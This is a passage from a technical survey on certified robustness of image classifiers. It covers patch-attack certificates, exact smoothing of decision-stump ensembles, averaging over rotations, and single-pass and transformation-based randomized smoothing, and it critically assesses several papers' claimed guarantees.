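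This rule assumes that every column under the patch had voted for the winner. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter count that checks each patch position separately, and several later methods use it. Suppose "truck" has 22 votes and "car" has 8, with the "car" votes at every fourth column. The lead of 14 fails the simple rule. But any eight neighbouring columns include two that already vote for "car", so the attacker can take at most six votes from "truck". That leaves at least 16 votes for "truck" and at most 14 for "car", so the picture is safe.

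Keeping a connected strip matters because a patch is likely to hit at least one pixel in a scattered selection. An earlier method, designed for attacks on scattered pixels, kept a random selection of single pixels. It certified at best 13% of CIFAR-10 pictures against 5 by 5 patches. It also had to sample selections rather than average over all of them, since there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

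A patch of side m touches (m + s − 1)² of the possible square blocks of side s. With s = 12, a 5 × 5 patch touches 256 of the 1,024 blocks, the same fraction (a quarter) as with columns of width 4. Smoothing with blocks certified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, almost as many as the 57.4% certified with columns, but it needs 1,024 runs of the network instead of 32.

### What removing the randomness added

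To measure the effect of exact counting, Levine and Feizi also ran column smoothing in the usual randomized way, with 10,000 random columns per image and 95% confidence. When each version used its best column width, exact counting raised certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches from 16.3% to 22.2% on MNIST and from 50.4% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10.

Sampling error can explain little of this gain. With columns of width 4, the randomized procedure requires a vote share above 0.5 + 8/32 = 0.75, so the top class must have at least 25 of the 32 votes, a share of 0.781. With 10,000 draws, the confidence bound is only about 0.007 below the observed share, so a picture with 25 votes passes almost every time. As with splitting noise, the gain must come mostly from using the runner-up's count. For example, the randomized procedure rejects the picture with 20 votes for "truck" that the exact count certifies.

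Exact counting also makes it easy to let the base classifier abstain. Many columns of an MNIST digit are entirely black, and a classifier forced to vote on them picks an arbitrary class. Abstention raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, a much larger gain than exact counting alone had given. On CIFAR-10, where every strip of a photograph contains some information, abstention added less than one percentage point.

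On separate test pictures, the full method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.8%. The best earlier certified defence, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer, certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 and 60.4% of MNIST, where the full method certified 52.4%. On ImageNet, column smoothing certified only 13.9% of pictures against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

### Patch certificates after 2020

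Much of the later progress came from better base classifiers, with the counting rule unchanged. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small tiles and processes them as a set. The transformer can skip tiles that are completely hidden, which saves most of the computation. Classifying 1,024 ImageNet pictures took 31.5 seconds instead of 149.5. Using only every tenth column reduced this to 3.2 seconds, but lowered certified accuracy from 38.3% to 36.9% for patches covering 2% of the picture, and from 43.8% to 36.9% for patches covering 1%.

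Column voting still requires the network to classify a picture from a narrow strip. Other defences hide only a small part of the picture, using masks large enough to cover the patch. The best known is PatchCleanser (2022). *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses it with 36 masks, placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies.

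PatchCleanser first runs the network with each mask alone and returns the answer if it is the same for every mask. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority answer and adds every possible second mask. If the differing answer stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If no differing answer does, it returns the majority answer. The certificate requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks.

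The proof relies on some mask M covering the patch. With M in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the answer under M is correct and no second mask can change it. A wrong answer under a different mask cannot survive every second mask, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label. So the correct label either has the majority or is the only dissenting answer that survives.

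This is an exact check of a finite list, but it demands unanimity instead of averaging. On ImageNet it now beats voting, as results from Salman and colleagues and from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, show for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture:

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Column voting, convolutional network (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% |
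| Column voting, vision transformer (2021) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| VOT, a later voting method (2024) | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE, a later masking method (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |

Requiring unanimity works poorly when a mask can hide the detail that distinguishes one class from another. On German traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of pictures with a normally trained network, because a mask over the centre hides the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 50 or 80. Training the same network on masked signs raised the figure to 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. They tested 2,000 pictures and trained each network once.

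*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5% on ImageNet for 2% patches, with a single round of masks. It proves that at least k masks cover every patch, but not that the decision rule then recovers the right label. The rule returns a class predicted under exactly k masks, or the majority class if there is none. If k = 6 and seven masks give the true class while all the others give the attacker's, there may be no class with exactly six predictions, and the majority class is wrong. Without a proof that excludes such cases, the 75.5% is not comparable with the certified accuracies in the table.

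Masking certificates also assume that the picture is clean when the check runs. If a patch has already changed the network's answer, covering the patch restores the original answer, so the masked copies disagree with the unmasked picture and the check fails. MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once. In an attack with 16-pixel patches on 500 ImageNet pictures, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the pictures that fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none. The check is harder to pass with the extra masks, and certified accuracy on clean pictures was 57.8%, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE.

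Voting remains useful when a system returns several candidate classes, since masking needs every copy to agree on one. Suppose "panda" has nine votes, "dog" and "cat" have four each, and a patch controls three of the votes for "panda". The attack could leave "panda" with six votes and raise either rival to seven, so comparing the classes in pairs guarantees "panda" only a place in the top three. But raising both rivals to six would take four votes, and the attacker has three. The method of Zhou, Wang and colleagues accounts for the rivals having to share those three votes, and guarantees "panda" a place in the top two.

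In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) handle pictures that contain several objects by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and certifying each answer. On the everyday scenes of MS-COCO, average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, was 85.3% on clean pictures and at least 44.9% under any single patch.

### Exact smoothing of decision stumps

For some models, the exact effect of Gaussian noise on the output is easy to compute. A decision stump compares one input feature with a threshold and returns one of two values. An ensemble averages many stumps and, in a two-class task, chooses class 1 if the average exceeds one half. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) compute exactly how often such an ensemble returns each class under noise.

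The method first groups the stumps by feature. Stumps that use the same feature add up to a step function of it, and the normal distribution gives the probability that the noisy value lands on each step. For example, if a feature has the value 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and the noise has σ = 0.2, the noisy value stays above the threshold with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Because the noise is independent across features, so are the outputs of the step functions.

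The method then adds one feature at a time and keeps a table of the probability of every possible total. This is dynamic programming: each row of the table follows from the row before it. If P(i, t) is the probability that the first i features add up to t, then

P(i, t) = Σ p(i, j) · P(i − 1, t − g(i, j)),

where the sum runs over the steps j of feature i, g(i, j) is the output on a step, and p(i, j) is the probability of landing on it. Take three features with one stump each, which return 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and otherwise 0:

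| | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first feature | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After the second | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0 |
| After the third | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

The average exceeds one half when the total is 2 or 3, which has probability 0.902. With p = 0.902, the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.29σ that does not depend on a confidence level.

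The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep the table small, Horváth and colleagues round every stump's output to a grid, typically of 100 steps, so that many combinations share the same total. They round before smoothing, and the certificate is exact for the rounded ensemble, which is the model in use. Certifying about 2,000 handwritten digits with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in total.

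The results far exceed those of the previous best method for stumps, by Wang and colleagues, which bounds the worst case without smoothing:

| Task | ℓ2 radius | Certified, earlier method | Certified, exact smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.8 | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| Two types of shoe | 0.4 | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.7 | 60.6% | 82.5% |

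The two methods also train their ensembles differently, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of exact calculation. A comparison with ordinary sampling comes closer to doing so. For telling 1 from 5, the exact calculation gave an average certified radius 33% larger than 100,000 samples did. It also avoids the cap that sampling puts on the radius.

Horváth and colleagues also cover tables that mix numerical and categorical features, such as occupation. For each categorical feature, they compute the most that changing it could shift the total. They then add up the largest of these shifts and move the whole distribution by that sum. On census data, accuracy averaged over the two income classes was 77.5% without changes, and 53.9% when the guarantee covered a change to one categorical feature and an ℓ2 change of 0.5 in the numerical features.

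The method restricts the model, because the table works only if the total is a sum of independent terms, one per feature. A deep network mixes its inputs in every layer, so its output doesn't have this form, and the method does not apply to arbitrary networks. It also doesn't cover arbitrary ensembles of decision trees, because trees that test several features share some of them, which makes their outputs dependent.

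### Averaging over quarter-turns

Averaging over a finite set of transformations works with any network, deep or not. Let T turn a square picture by 90 degrees. Every pixel lands exactly on another pixel's place, so T only rearranges the values, and four turns restore the original: T⁴x = x. For a base score f, define the average

F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + f(T³x)].

Turning the input before averaging gives

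F(Tx) = ¼ [f(Tx) + f(T²x) + f(T³x) + f(T⁴x)].

The last term is f(x), so both lines contain the same four scores in a different order, and F(Tx) = F(x). Repeating the step covers turns of 180 and 270 degrees. If the scores for "truck" in the four orientations are 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 whichever orientation comes first. The program should add the four scores in a fixed order, such as smallest to largest, because rounding can otherwise change the last digit.

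The proof requires only that performing two of the set's transformations in a row gives another member, and that each member has an inverse in the set. Such a set is called a group. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) states that averaging over a group makes any real-valued function invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when a member of the group transforms the input. For finite groups, the average is known as the Reynolds operator, the name used in *A Computationally Efficient Neural Network Invariant to the Action of Symmetry Subgroups* (2020). Adding mirror images to the quarter-turns gives a group of eight transformations. Whole-pixel shifts also form a finite group if content that leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one, though moving a real camera brings new scenery into view instead.

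Unlike the others, this guarantee holds even if the top two classes are nearly tied, because the scores are identical in all four orientations. It doesn't cover any other change to the picture, and it can force mistakes. A half-turn makes a handwritten 6 look like a 9, so an averaged classifier has to give both the same scores.

According to *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), averaging predictions over transformed copies of an input is appealing in practice because it requires no change to the network or its training, only one run per transformation. The alternative is to build the symmetry into the network's layers. *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (2018) calls this the intrinsic approach and calls averaging symmetrization.

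Some methods avoid running the network for every transformation in the group. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) proves that averaging over a subset is enough if transforming the input transforms the subset correspondingly. For example, if someone may add any constant to a list of numbers, subtracting the mean first removes the constant, although the group of possible constants is infinite. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) always selects one standard version of the input. For quarter-turns, a program could turn each picture until its brightest quadrant is at the top left and run the network once. However, when the two brightest quadrants are almost equally bright, a tiny pixel change can switch the chosen orientation and make the score jump.

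### Why the argument fails at 10 degrees

The 36 rotations by multiples of 10 degrees also form a group in geometry, but not on a pixel grid, where interpolation replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. If a black picture has a single white pixel of brightness 1 at (3, 1), measured from the centre, rotating it by 10 degrees with bilinear interpolation leaves the brightest pixel with a value of only 0.40. Rotating back by 10 degrees does not undo the blur. The pixel at (3, 1) then has a value of 0.33, and the rest of its brightness remains spread over the neighbours.

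For the same reason, two rotations by 10 degrees give a blurrier picture than one rotation by 20 degrees, and 36 rotations by 10 degrees do not restore the original. Rotating within a square frame also cuts off the picture's corners and leaves black areas in their place. The averages for the original and rotated pictures therefore use different sets of 36 images, so the scores no longer cancel. The averages may still be close, but the proof puts no limit on their difference.

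Even with perfect interpolation, the average would be invariant only to rotations by multiples of 10 degrees, not to a camera tilt of 5 degrees. Finer steps narrow the gaps but don't remove them, so certifying a whole range of angles requires either random sampling or bounds that also hold between the tested angles.

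## Single-pass approximations of the smoothed classifier

A deep network's average output under Gaussian noise cannot be computed exactly, and estimating it by sampling with 100,000 runs per image is too slow for most live systems. Several methods instead estimate the average with one run of a network, or a few dozen. The smoothing theorem applies only to the true average, so a valid certificate must account for the estimate's error.

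### Training a network to match its own average

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, train a network whose ordinary output should equal the Gaussian average of an earlier network. They start from a result that Bishop proved in 1995. Suppose training minimizes the squared error (f(x) − y)² and adds noise η with variance σ² to the input. For a single input value, f(x + η) is roughly f(x) + η·f′(x). The noise averages to zero, so the expected error is roughly

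(f(x) − y)² + σ²·f′(x)².

Training with noise therefore acts like a penalty on large gradients of the network's output with respect to its input. This approximation drops a curvature term, which is small if the network already fits its labels.

Campbell and colleagues use this link in reverse and penalize slopes in order to imitate averaging. Their justification is the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a solid. If f is the starting temperature and heat spreads at rate σ²/2, the temperature at time 1 is exactly the Gaussian average of f. A computer can solve the equation in small time steps, and each step amounts to a minimization. Starting from a trained network f⁰, they train five more in turn. Each new network v minimizes the average, over the training pictures, of

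½‖v(x) − fᵏ(x)‖² + λ(hσ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

The first term keeps v close to its predecessor fᵏ, and the second flattens v. The time step is h = 1/5, ∇v contains the gradients of all class scores, and λ is a user-chosen weight. These steps do not use the original labels.

The certificate follows from the margin argument. After Gaussian averaging, a score between 0 and 1 has Lipschitz constant at most 1/(σ√(2π)), the steepest slope of Φ(x/σ). A lead of d therefore gives the radius

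σ√(π/2)·d ≈ 1.25σd.

With σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.75, the radius is 0.094, which is also the median that Campbell and colleagues report on CIFAR-10. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network.

### When the network only approximates the average

The theorem behind this radius assumes that v is exactly a Gaussian average, which training doesn't achieve. The heat equation requires the penalty to act equally everywhere, but training applies it only at the training images. Five time steps are also coarse. With λ = 5, the value for CIFAR-10, each step flattens the network ten times as much as the equation prescribes. This wouldn't invalidate the certificate by itself, because it corresponds to averaging over more noise. On ImageNet, the squared distance grew too large early in training, so Campbell and colleagues replaced it with another measure. The derivation doesn't hold as stated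 for that measure.

Suppose that every score of the trained network stays within e of a true Gaussian average, at x and at all pictures nearby. The average's lead at x may then be 2e smaller than the observed lead, and the trained network may lose another 2e at the altered picture. The radius shrinks to

1.25σ(d − 4e).

In the example above, an error of 0.05 reduces the radius from 0.094 to 0.069, and an error of 0.19 reduces it to zero. Campbell and colleagues give no bound on e, so the single-run radius is an estimate. Testing individual pictures can't establish a bound, because a network can match the average at every tested picture and differ sharply from it on pictures in between.

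Campbell and colleagues calculated their certified accuracies by running the usual sampling procedure on the trained network, with 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 picture, skipping only the small first batch that guesses the top class. These certificates are statistically valid, but they apply to the network's majority vote over noisy copies, not its answer from a single run. The method therefore mainly speeds up classification. On an ordinary processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 0.005 seconds instead of 0.048, while certifying it took 13.6 seconds instead of 13.7.

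By this measure, the trained network beat randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1. On ImageNet, where each of the five steps took about two days, Campbell and colleagues stopped training early and certified fewer images than randomized smoothing did. Attacks suggest that the training makes single-run answers more robust. Under a standard gradient-based attack, the median size of a successful change rose from 0.71 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the attack had to push the right class out of the top five, it rose from 1.03 to 2.29.

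### Passing noise through a linearized network

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* leaves the network as it is and approximates the effect of noise on it. The method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, separates the last layer W, which computes the class scores, from the feature extractor φ, which comprises all earlier layers. It then linearizes the feature extractor around the picture:

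φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε,

where J contains the slopes of the features at x. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the picture becomes Gaussian noise in the features. The method also treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution fitted after training. Combining the two gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores, with mean μ_k and variance v_k for class k.

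The next step converts these scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of K probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters are

α_k = (1/v_k) · [1 − 2/K + e^(μ_k) · (e^(−μ₁) + … + e^(−μ_K)) / K²].

This formula ignores correlations between the scores. The method draws 100,000 lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often the top class has the highest probability. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count and substitutes it for p in R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The draws take little compute because they don't require running the network.

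The reported certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 are far above those of ordinary sampling:

| Dataset and method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sampling, trained without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sampling, trained with noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged, trained without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |
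| ImageNet, sampling, trained with noise | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged, trained without noise | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, certification with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

The paper describes these certificates as formal and statistically sound. However, the confidence interval bounds how often the top class wins among draws from the Dirichlet distribution, while the smoothing theorem depends on how often the network returns that class on noisy images. More draws narrow the interval around the Dirichlet frequency but do not bring that frequency any closer to the network's.

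The theoretical results don't close this gap. The derivation of the Gaussian scores assumes small noise, but with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, which is half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. A network's gradients at x are a poor guide to its behaviour that far away. A second theorem bounds the difference between the Gaussian scores, converted to probabilities, and the Dirichlet distribution. It assumes that the scores vary little, and its bound omits the linearization error and contains a constant that the procedure never computes or subtracts.

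That error can be large. Suppose the scores are flat around x, but the class changes once noise moves the image by more than σ in one direction. The top class then has probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so the correct radius is σ. The linearized network has zero slope, so the input noise adds no variance to its scores. If the weights are nearly certain too, all 100,000 draws give the same class and the method certifies a radius of about 3.8σ.

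The CIFAR-10 results suggest that errors of this kind are common. For networks trained without noise, direct sampling confirmed a majority for the right class on 8.4% of pictures, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified such a majority on 85.4%. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, because with 100,000 votes the confidence bound is at most half a percentage point below the observed share. If both figures are for the same network and pictures, at least 77% of the pictures received a certificate for a majority that direct sampling did not find.

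The certificates are no more plausible for the unsmoothed network. Campbell and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network of the same family and found that the median successful perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 0.49. A network like that cannot have a true certified accuracy of 81% at radius 0.5. The single-pass method is faster, but its radii are not proven for either the smoothed or the unsmoothed classifier.

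### Learning to predict the radius

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered picture. To produce the training targets, they run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training picture, which takes 500 million runs for CIFAR-10. The predictor starts as a copy of the base classifier, and only its last layer changes during training.

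Since the predictor can be overconfident, Park and colleagues measure its errors on held-out pictures. For each picture, they use sampling to find a lower bound on the true vote share of the predicted class, and subtract this bound from the predicted share to get the overestimate. They choose a correction δ large enough to cover a set fraction of the overestimates. With 999 held-out pictures and a permitted miss rate of 24.9%, for example, δ is the 751st smallest overestimate. A new picture with predicted share q gets the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). For σ = 0.25, q = 0.90 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.26, compared with 0.32 without the correction.

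On CIFAR-10, this method certified 70.3% of pictures at radius 0, compared with 70.9% for full sampling, and the gap was at most 0.84 percentage points on all four datasets. It needs one run per picture instead of 10,000, so the computation saved makes up for the preparation after about 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Park and colleagues allowed both methods a failure rate of 25% in this comparison, far above the usual 0.1%. A lower failure rate requires a larger δ and gives smaller radii.

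The 25% is a share of all pictures, including those that receive no certificate. If the method certifies 40% of pictures, all the permitted failures could be among them, so up to 62.5% of the certificates could be false. The guarantee also assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the held-out ones. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring and recalibration if the source changes, but pictures chosen by an attacker violate the assumption immediately.

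The certified ball applies to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system runs the predictor, an ordinary network. An attacker could therefore change the predictor's answer with a small change to the image, even where the smoothed classifier's answer is provably stable.

### Controlling the average rate of false approvals

The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* account for attacked pictures. The proxy adds noise to the picture once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the user runs the full sampling certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures. Only pictures that fail this certificate can be falsely approved, so the threshold must be high enough that the proxy rarely approves noisy copies of those pictures.

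The permitted rate includes an allowance for attacks. Because the proxy adds Gaussian noise before it decides, the smoothing theorem limits how much a change of size r can raise the probability of approval. To keep false approvals at or below 5% under attack, their rate on clean pictures must not exceed

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

which is 1.6% for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The guarantee is that, for any attack within r, on average at most 5% of pictures have both a changed prediction and an approval.

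On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of pictures, while full sampling certified 70%. The proxy needed 51 runs, 50 of them to determine the label, while full sampling needed 2,000. At r = 0.5, the proxy approved 29% and full sampling certified 55%. A slower variant uses full sampling whenever the proxy rejects a picture. At r = 0.14, it needed 829 runs on average and approved 72% of pictures, more than full sampling alone because the total includes some false approvals.

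A guarantee of this kind is of little use for judging any one picture. It allows an average of 50 false approvals per 1,000 pictures. If the proxy approves 500 of them, one approval in ten may be false, with no way to tell which from the guarantee. False approvals can also be more common in some classes than in others. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, full sampling failed to confirm about 6% of approvals overall, but 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships.

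Ordinary sampling gives a stronger guarantee because its 0.1% error probability applies to each image separately, however unusual the image is. Anyone who doubts a certificate can repeat the procedure with new draws, and a false certificate is very unlikely to appear again. Repetition cannot check the prediction of Park and colleagues, because it gives the same radius every time.

### Repeatable answers and exact certificates

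Sampling also becomes repeatable if a system stores its random draws and reuses them for every image. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) analyse this approach for any randomized classifier in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*. They draw the randomness t times in advance and take the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. For a randomized certificate, they take the median of the t radii.

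Their theorem covers inputs on which the randomized classifier errs with probability below ½ − η under every allowed alteration. If an attacker can choose among A alterations of each input, then

t = (100/η²) · log(A/δ)

stored draws are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws, the fixed classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs beyond those that the theorem doesn't cover. The guarantee is thus still statistical, and it is an average over inputs. An unlucky set of draws stays in use and causes the same failures every time.

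The logarithm keeps t finite, but t can still be enormous. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 grey levels, there are 17^3072 possible alterations. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires about 87 million draws. In their experiment, Ahmadi and colleagues used only 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed random filters. Under a standard attack, the networks' vote was correct on 63.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. This test covers only known attacks, so it does not certify robustness.

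Storing the draws of Gaussian smoothing doesn't make its certificate exact, because the radius formula applies to the average over all possible noise. Suppose x is a one-dimensional input, the noise has σ = 1, and 100,000 draws are stored. The base classifier returns "car" only in intervals a billionth wide, one around each point x + 0.01 + η_i, where η_i is a stored draw, and "truck" everywhere else. Fresh noise added to x almost never lands in these intervals, so the base classifier returns "truck" with a probability above 0.9999, and the true smoothed classifier is stable far beyond a distance of 0.01. But at x + 0.01, adding any stored draw gives a point inside one of the intervals, so all 100,000 predictions are "car".

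An attacker who knows the stored random draws can search for a change to the input that causes errors on many of them at once. Levine and Feizi's splitting method also fixes its random offsets in advance, but its certificate is exact because the proof applies to the stored offsets.

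## Random sampling over rotations, translations and scalings

Smoothing can also average over the parameter of a transformation. If the vote is taken over copies of an image rotated by many random angles, it changes slowly as the input rotates, so it can yield a certificate for rotations up to a certain number of degrees. The same idea applies to shifts, zoom factors and camera position.

### Noise on the angle

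Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the Gaussian formula to transformation parameters instead of pixels. Suppose that rotations add up, so that turning a picture by γ and then by β is the same as turning it by γ + β. The smoothed classifier draws β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If someone has already turned the picture by γ, the base classifier receives the original turned by γ + β, so the distribution of angles is the same except that it is centred on γ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's argument for pixel noise works equally well with one random number as with thousands. If the top class has a vote share of p, the answer therefore cannot change for any rotation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

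With σ = 10° and a 90% vote, the certified angle is 10° × 1.28 = 12.8°. As with pixel noise, σ and the vote share alone cannot certify a larger angle. For example, a base classifier that returns "truck" below 12.8° and "car" above it gives "truck" 90% of the votes on the upright picture, but exactly half after the picture is rotated by 12.8°.

The vote share p still has to be estimated by sampling. If the network assigns 900 of 1,000 rotated copies to the top class, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.867, and the certified angle drops to 11.1°. The formula is exact in this ideal case, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from sampling the votes. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the network alone.

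### Where the addition rule fails

Real pictures violate the rule for the same reasons that defeated the average over 36 rotations: interpolation blurs them at every turn, and content leaves the frame. The loss at the borders affects even whole-pixel shifts, which need no interpolation. Take a row of five pixels with the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, shift it two places to the right, and then shift it back:

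| What fills the edge | After the shift | After shifting back |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30, 0, 0 |
| Mirrored content | 30, 20, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 |
| Content from the opposite edge | 40, 50, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |

Only the wrap-around shift restores the row. In the other cases, no later shift can recover the values 40 and 50.

Fischer and colleagues tested how well the guarantee holds when these errors are ignored. They computed the ideal radius for 30 pictures from each dataset, rotated each picture by 100 random angles within its radius, and checked whether the smoothed classifier's answer changed. It changed for 14 of the 30 pictures on CIFAR-10, one on ImageNet and none on MNIST, though the formula should have ruled out any change. Blackening everything outside a central circle, which removes the border problem, lowered the CIFAR-10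 count to ten. When they also replaced each double rotation with a single rotation by the summed angle, no violations remained.

Even without a proof of robustness, the plain vote is a useful defence. An attack that chose the worst of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 91% to 26%, but a vote over rotated copies classified 85% of the same attacked images correctly. The attack targeted the network, so one designed against the vote might cause more errors.

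### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

The repair is to make the classifier insensitive to the difference in pixels. Let E be an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between the image rotated twice and the image rotated once by the sum of the two angles. If an inner classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance E of the once-rotated image, it assigns both images the same class. The addition rule then holds for the classes even though it fails for the pixels. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing provides such an inner classifier.

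The program draws random angles and, at each one, classifies many copies of the image with added pixel noise. It checks that the majority among these copies is large enough to guarantee the radius E, then counts the votes across the angles. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used E = 0.55 and pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the majority's share at each angle has to exceed Φ(0.55/0.3), or 96.7%. With 200 angles and 15,000 noisy copies at each, one certificate required three million runs of the network and took almost six minutes.

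The limit E has to hold whichever angle the attacker chose. For small pictures, Fischer and colleagues split the attacker's range into short pieces and apply interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel through the calculation. This gives a proven maximum over the attacker's angles. They treat the random angles of the smoothing step statistically: they draw a sample, count how often the error exceeds E, and compute an upper bound ρ on the share of exceptions. The certified angle becomes

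(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(q + ρ)),

where q is the runner-up's share. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, this costs less than a tenth of a degree. The larger cost is the accuracy lost to pixel noise, so they keep E small by masking the corners and blurring each picture slightly before classification.

The certified model is the double vote. Both Gaussian formulas are exact, as is the interval bound where it is used. The inner and outer vote shares and the share of exceptions are statistical estimates, with an overall confidence of 99% per certificate instead of the usual 99.9%.

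### One picture or a distribution of pictures

If a system receives an altered picture x′ and certifies its class against pixel changes up to a distance r, the certificate also covers the unknown original x, provided that the alteration was no larger than r. This does not hold for rotations, because turning x′ back does not restore x. Certifying x′ against further rotations therefore gives no assurance that x has the same class.

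For their individual guarantee, Fischer and colleagues work backwards from the input image. They compute the range of values that each pixel of the original image could have had, given the possible rotation angles. In their example, the angle lies between 23 and 26 degrees, and one pixel of the original digit must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. They then bound the interpolation error over all original images whose pixel values lie in these ranges.

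On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was right on 82% of images, and for 81% it certified that the upright original had the same class. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%. The method fails on ImageNet because the recovered ranges are so wide that the bound on E is about 40, while the pixel noise can absorb at most about 2.

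A distributional guarantee is easier to obtain because it starts from clean test images, and knowing the original image makes the error bound tighter. The certified share of the test set is an estimate of how often the classifier will withstand rotations of new images from the same source, but it does not certify any individual new image.

Fischer and colleagues also offer a compromise. They fix one value of E in advance, large enough for about 99% of pictures, and use it for every picture that arrives. Each one can then get a certificate, but the certificate is unreliable for the remaining 1%, and the user cannot tell which pictures those are. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was:

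| Dataset | E fixed in advance | E computed for each test picture |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19% | 22% |
| ImageNet, random angles only | 6% | 11% |

Sampling 200 angles instead of 50 raised the last figure to 16%. The ImageNet results guarantee less than the others. The interval calculation was too slow for large images, so Fischer and colleagues replaced the proven maximum error with the largest error at ten random angles. The certificates therefore cover an attacker who tries ten random angles, but not one who searches for the worst angle. The same applies to the 50% they report for a simplified ImageNet with ten classes. All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed a programming error that had affected the original ones.

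### Transformations that combine exactly

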